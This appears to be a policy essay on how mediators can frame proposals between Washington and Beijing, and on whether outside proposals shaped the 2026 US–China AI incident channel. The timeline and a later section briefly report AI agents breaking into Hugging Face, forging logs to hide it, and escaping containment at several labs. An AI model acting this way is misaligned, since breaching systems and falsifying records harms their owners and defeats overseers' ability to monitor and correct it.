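Publishing the terms makes sense only after private talks have failed. Withdrawing the draft is better if either government says it would refuse even if it were certain the other would comply, or if the two have started bargaining directly and the mediator's text is hindering them. Mediators may be slow to withdraw a draft because their reputation and funding often depend on having a process to run.

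### Conditional, confidential and silent replies

Governments often accept a proposal on conditions. Washington might accept the chip budget if rented chips count towards it, and Beijing might accept if they don't, in which case there is no deal even though both have said yes. The mediator should write each condition into the text as a clause and ask the government whether it would sign that version. If the government won't say, its conditional yes is probably a polite refusal. The United States and Britain gave a similar answer in 1962, when they accepted the neutral states' memorandum as "one of the bases" for talks.

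When a party replies in confidence, the mediator needs to know what it may pass on. It can ask for permission point by point. Beijing, for example, might let it reveal an objection to the reporting rule but not the number of chips China would accept. Unofficial talks are even easier for governments to disown. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI, said on his podcast with Hass that governments have "total deniability" about what such talks produce. This makes it easier for officials to borrow an idea without anyone being able to prove later that they did.

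A third kind of reply is silence, which counts as acceptance under the silence procedure that the UN facilitators used for the scientific panel's terms. Any delegation can "break silence" by objecting before the deadline, which sends the text back for more talks. During the pandemic in 2020, the General Assembly took decisions this way and gave members at least 72 hours to object. The procedure suits a large group because a government can let through a text it dislikes without voting for it.

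The procedure would work less well between Washington and Beijing. With only two parties, a government that stayed silent would know the other had objected if the text failed. Staying silent also commits a government only weakly, as the later American opposition to the UN's scientific panel showed. The two governments could still use the procedure for small matters, such as renewing a list of contacts.

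### Signs that a proposal is failing

| Failure | Early sign | What the mediator can do |
|---|---|---|
| One side sees the text as the other's | Its officials describe their own policy when reporters ask about the text | Ask that side to draft the next changes |
| An early leak | Reporters know how one government replied | Tell both governments at once and pause the exchange of drafts |
| Vague words that each side reads differently | The two governments summarise the same phrase in different ways | Ask both to apply the phrase to the same few invented cases |
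| Negotiators who cannot bind their government | Ministries contradict each other, or every small change needs new instructions | Ask who will sign, and who could overrule that person |

After the September summit, a foreign reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, that the new AI mechanism looked more like the American approach than the Chinese one. Guo replied that China had always wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance and would also keep in touch with Washington through the dialogue, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He neither accepted nor rejected the description. A mediator might take this as a sign that the next text needs a recognisably Chinese element.

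A leak doesn't always do lasting damage. Reuters' *US, China may discuss AI safety in September ahead of Trump-Xi summit* cited anonymous sources on the topics and possible participants about two weeks before the September talks. A White House official denied that any such meeting was planned, but the talks still took place. Leaking these details is less harmful than leaking what a government would concede.

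After the Beijing summit in May, the US and Chinese governments both used a version of the phrase "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two accounts and found that Washington emphasized deals and Beijing a doctrine. Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity". It probably is useful in a general description of the relationship, but it would cause serious problems in a clause that told inspectors when they could enter a data centre.

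Negotiators' lack of authority is a particular problem for an incident channel, because the person who answers may be unable to say anything. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which could take days. American negotiators have to worry about Congress. In May, Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he would be "very wary" of an AI channel with China because he thought it would probably lead to theft of intellectual property.

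### Four questions about influence

If a later agreement resembles a mediator's proposal, four questions help to judge whether the proposal influenced it.

1. Did the proposal come first? The date to compare it with is when the negotiators began discussing the idea, which may be months before they announced anything. The proposal's publication date can mislead too, if its writers had already shown it to officials.
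2. Does the agreement share the proposal's distinctive features? A hotline is an obvious response to the risk of misunderstanding, so two people can easily think of it separately. An unusual counting rule is better evidence.
3. Did someone carry the proposal to the negotiators? This could be an adviser, a go-between or an official who had attended unofficial talks.
4. Do other causes explain the result just as well?

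Invented numbers can illustrate the second question. Suppose a researcher initially sees a 20% chance that a proposal influenced an agreement. If a hotline would appear in 90% of influenced agreements and 70% of the others, finding one raises the estimate only to 24%. If an odd counting rule would appear in 50% of influenced agreements and only 5% of the others, finding it raises the estimate to 71%.

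Xi's wording on strategic stability passes the test easily. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) noted that the White House used Xi's phrase in its fact sheet, and the Carnegie Endowment considered Trump's acceptance of the framework unexpected. The phrase was new and came from Beijing, and Xi could put it to Trump in person, so it is hard to think of another reason why the White House would have chosen nearly the same words. But Liu's comparison shows that a government can adopt another's phrase and mean something different by it.

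### How the incident channel came about

The idea of a channel is older than any of the 2026 proposals. When Xi met Biden in Woodside, California, in November 2023, the Chinese side already seemed to want what *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times story, calls a red phone for AI emergencies. The official talks in Geneva in 2024, which Ryan Hass of Brookings called "shambolic", did not produce one. The main events of 2026 were these:

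- 14–15 May: Trump and Xi met in Beijing. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set up shared guardrails. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- July: AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and outside researchers later found that the agents had forged logs to cover their tracks.
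- 5 September: Reuters reported that Washington had floated the idea of asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks.
- 17 September: AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) described proposals that two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had published the week before.
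- 20 September: Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. He told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, as The Straits Times reported.
- 25–26 September: After the Washington summit, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.
- 19–20 November: Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Back at the White House the next day, Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

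The New York talks seem to have mattered more than the summit. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, the economic officials in New York had already discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings.

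### How the two governments described the results

The two accounts of the Washington summit are almost identical. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange by November and agreed on a channel for incidents. Xu's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry listed the same three points. Officials had probably settled this wording together. The visible difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", while the Chinese ministry continued to write "AI".

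The presidents described the purpose of their talks differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The remarks are compatible, but only Xi's sounds like a reason for an incident channel.

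The Chinese and American accounts differed more after Shenzhen. China's statement called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump never explained what the joint guardrails were, though he told Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". MLex had reported "shared guardrails" in May, so the term may have been in use for six months without anyone defining it.

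Bessent added that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Bessent's wording shifted within one interview from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". The second promise is much narrower, because it might not cover an automated system that shoots down a drone. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

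### What has happened since

The channel was still unfinished in November. Bessent said in a New York speech, which Sputnik reported on 11 November, that the two governments were setting it up. Eight days later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the governments had agreed only "in principle" to explore a notification mechanism and that its scope was unclear. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had said in September that such a mechanism would need designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. Neither government appears to have published any of these.

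The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). By 5 December neither government seems to have announced that it took place. They may have met quietly or delayed the round by a few weeks, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But other working groups announced their meetings. Military officials held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The new trade board's agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

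The channel has been announced but is not yet in operation, so only the announcement counts as an outcome when judging influence. Even a finished channel might go unused. American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023.

### Did the experts shape the channel?

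Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wrote the proposals that appeared in September. Sisson wanted only humans to be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted red lines around nuclear weapons and infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an odd operation was an accident or still under investigation.

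The timing is mostly evidence against the experts' influence. Officials had discussed an emergency channel before the May summit, and Reuters reported on 5 September, before the experts published, that Washington was already floating ideas about sharing information. Those ideas concerned laboratories rather than governments, though, so they differed somewhat from the system Bessent announced on 20 September. Sisson, Jiang or their colleagues may also have described their ideas to officials months earlier, since unofficial dialogues exist partly for that purpose.

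The announced channel has few of the proposals' distinctive features. The governments announced no red lines and no definition of human control. Jiang's hotline would have been military, but Bessent and He, who led the talks on the channel, both handle economic policy. Another proposal fits the channel at least as well. Shortly before the September talks, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommended a standing dialogue with notification procedures, modelled on an agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. Two groups arrived at a similar idea in the same month, which suggests that it was fairly obvious.

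There is better evidence that someone carried messages. Reuters' source described Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, as an important go-between who sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. Mundie co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, though Reuters did not identify it as the Brookings–Tsinghua one. On this account, he took the American government's ideas to China rather than the experts' ideas to the American government. This resembles good offices, except that Mundie is American and not neutral. It is also the clearest public sign that unofficial talks helped the official ones.

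Other causes explain the channel well. The July break-in made AI incidents concrete. *Sovereign Agents*, a later report by the Center for a New American Security, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all disclosed that summer that agents had escaped containment. The summit calendar added pressure. Hass argued in July that the presidents would not have announced a dialogue in May unless they expected some progress by September, and Chinese officials reportedly regarded the AI talks as a major result for the summit. An incident channel was about the least the two governments could agree on in that position.

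The September proposals therefore probably had little effect on the decision to create a channel, but they could still affect how it works, because its rules apparently haven't been written yet. The longer dialogue behind the proposals may have had more influence. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists among the dialogue's results parallel glossaries of AI terms and agreement on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions. That agreement resembles the statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024, but this is weak evidence of influence because the American government had already committed itself to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022. The glossaries' influence would be easier to trace if official texts began using their definitions.

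### Did the middle powers?

The call by leaders from 20 countries and the European Union cannot have prompted the American notification proposal, because the call came out a day after the proposal. It might have encouraged the two presidents to announce something that week, but by then their officials had already agreed to continue the talks. Middle powers, including Singapore, had asked for incident reporting before, and such requests may have made a channel look more normal, though that kind of influence leaves almost no evidence.

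Testing is a slightly better candidate. In his November speech, Bessent said he hoped the two governments would exchange norms for testing large models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The leaders' call had included a request for common testing standards seven weeks earlier, but others had made similar proposals. Bessent was speaking at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, whose unofficial dialogue had recommended compatible testing methods in 2025. MacCarthy and Schonander had also proposed exchanging such methods. With this many possible sources, the resemblance can't show that any one of them was responsible.

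A middle power may find it easier to agree on wording with one large power than to influence both. The Egyptian outlet El Balad (2026) reported that in late November the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting international governance of military AI, a role for the United Nations and continued dialogue on export controls. The Netherlands has unusual influence on these issues because ASML is Dutch. If a later US–China text repeated an unusual phrase from that statement, a researcher could investigate whether the phrase came from it.

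### The missing evidence

Dated drafts of the American notification proposal would help most, because they would show when officials first wrote it down and whether they changed it after the experts published. Mundie's messages would show whether he also brought Chinese suggestions back. Interviews with He Lifeng's staff might reveal whether Beijing asked for the channel, as it seems to have done in 2023, or accepted it to get a successful summit. Lists of who attended both the unofficial and the official talks would also help, though attending the talks does not prove that someone influenced them.

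Much of the evidence of a proposal's influence will stay secret for decades, particularly in China. A mediator can make its role easier to judge by depositing a dated copy of each draft in an archive and recording who received it. It can also include an unusual but harmless detail in the draft, such as counting incidents in 36-hour periods. If the same detail appeared in an agreement three years later, it would probably not be a coincidence.
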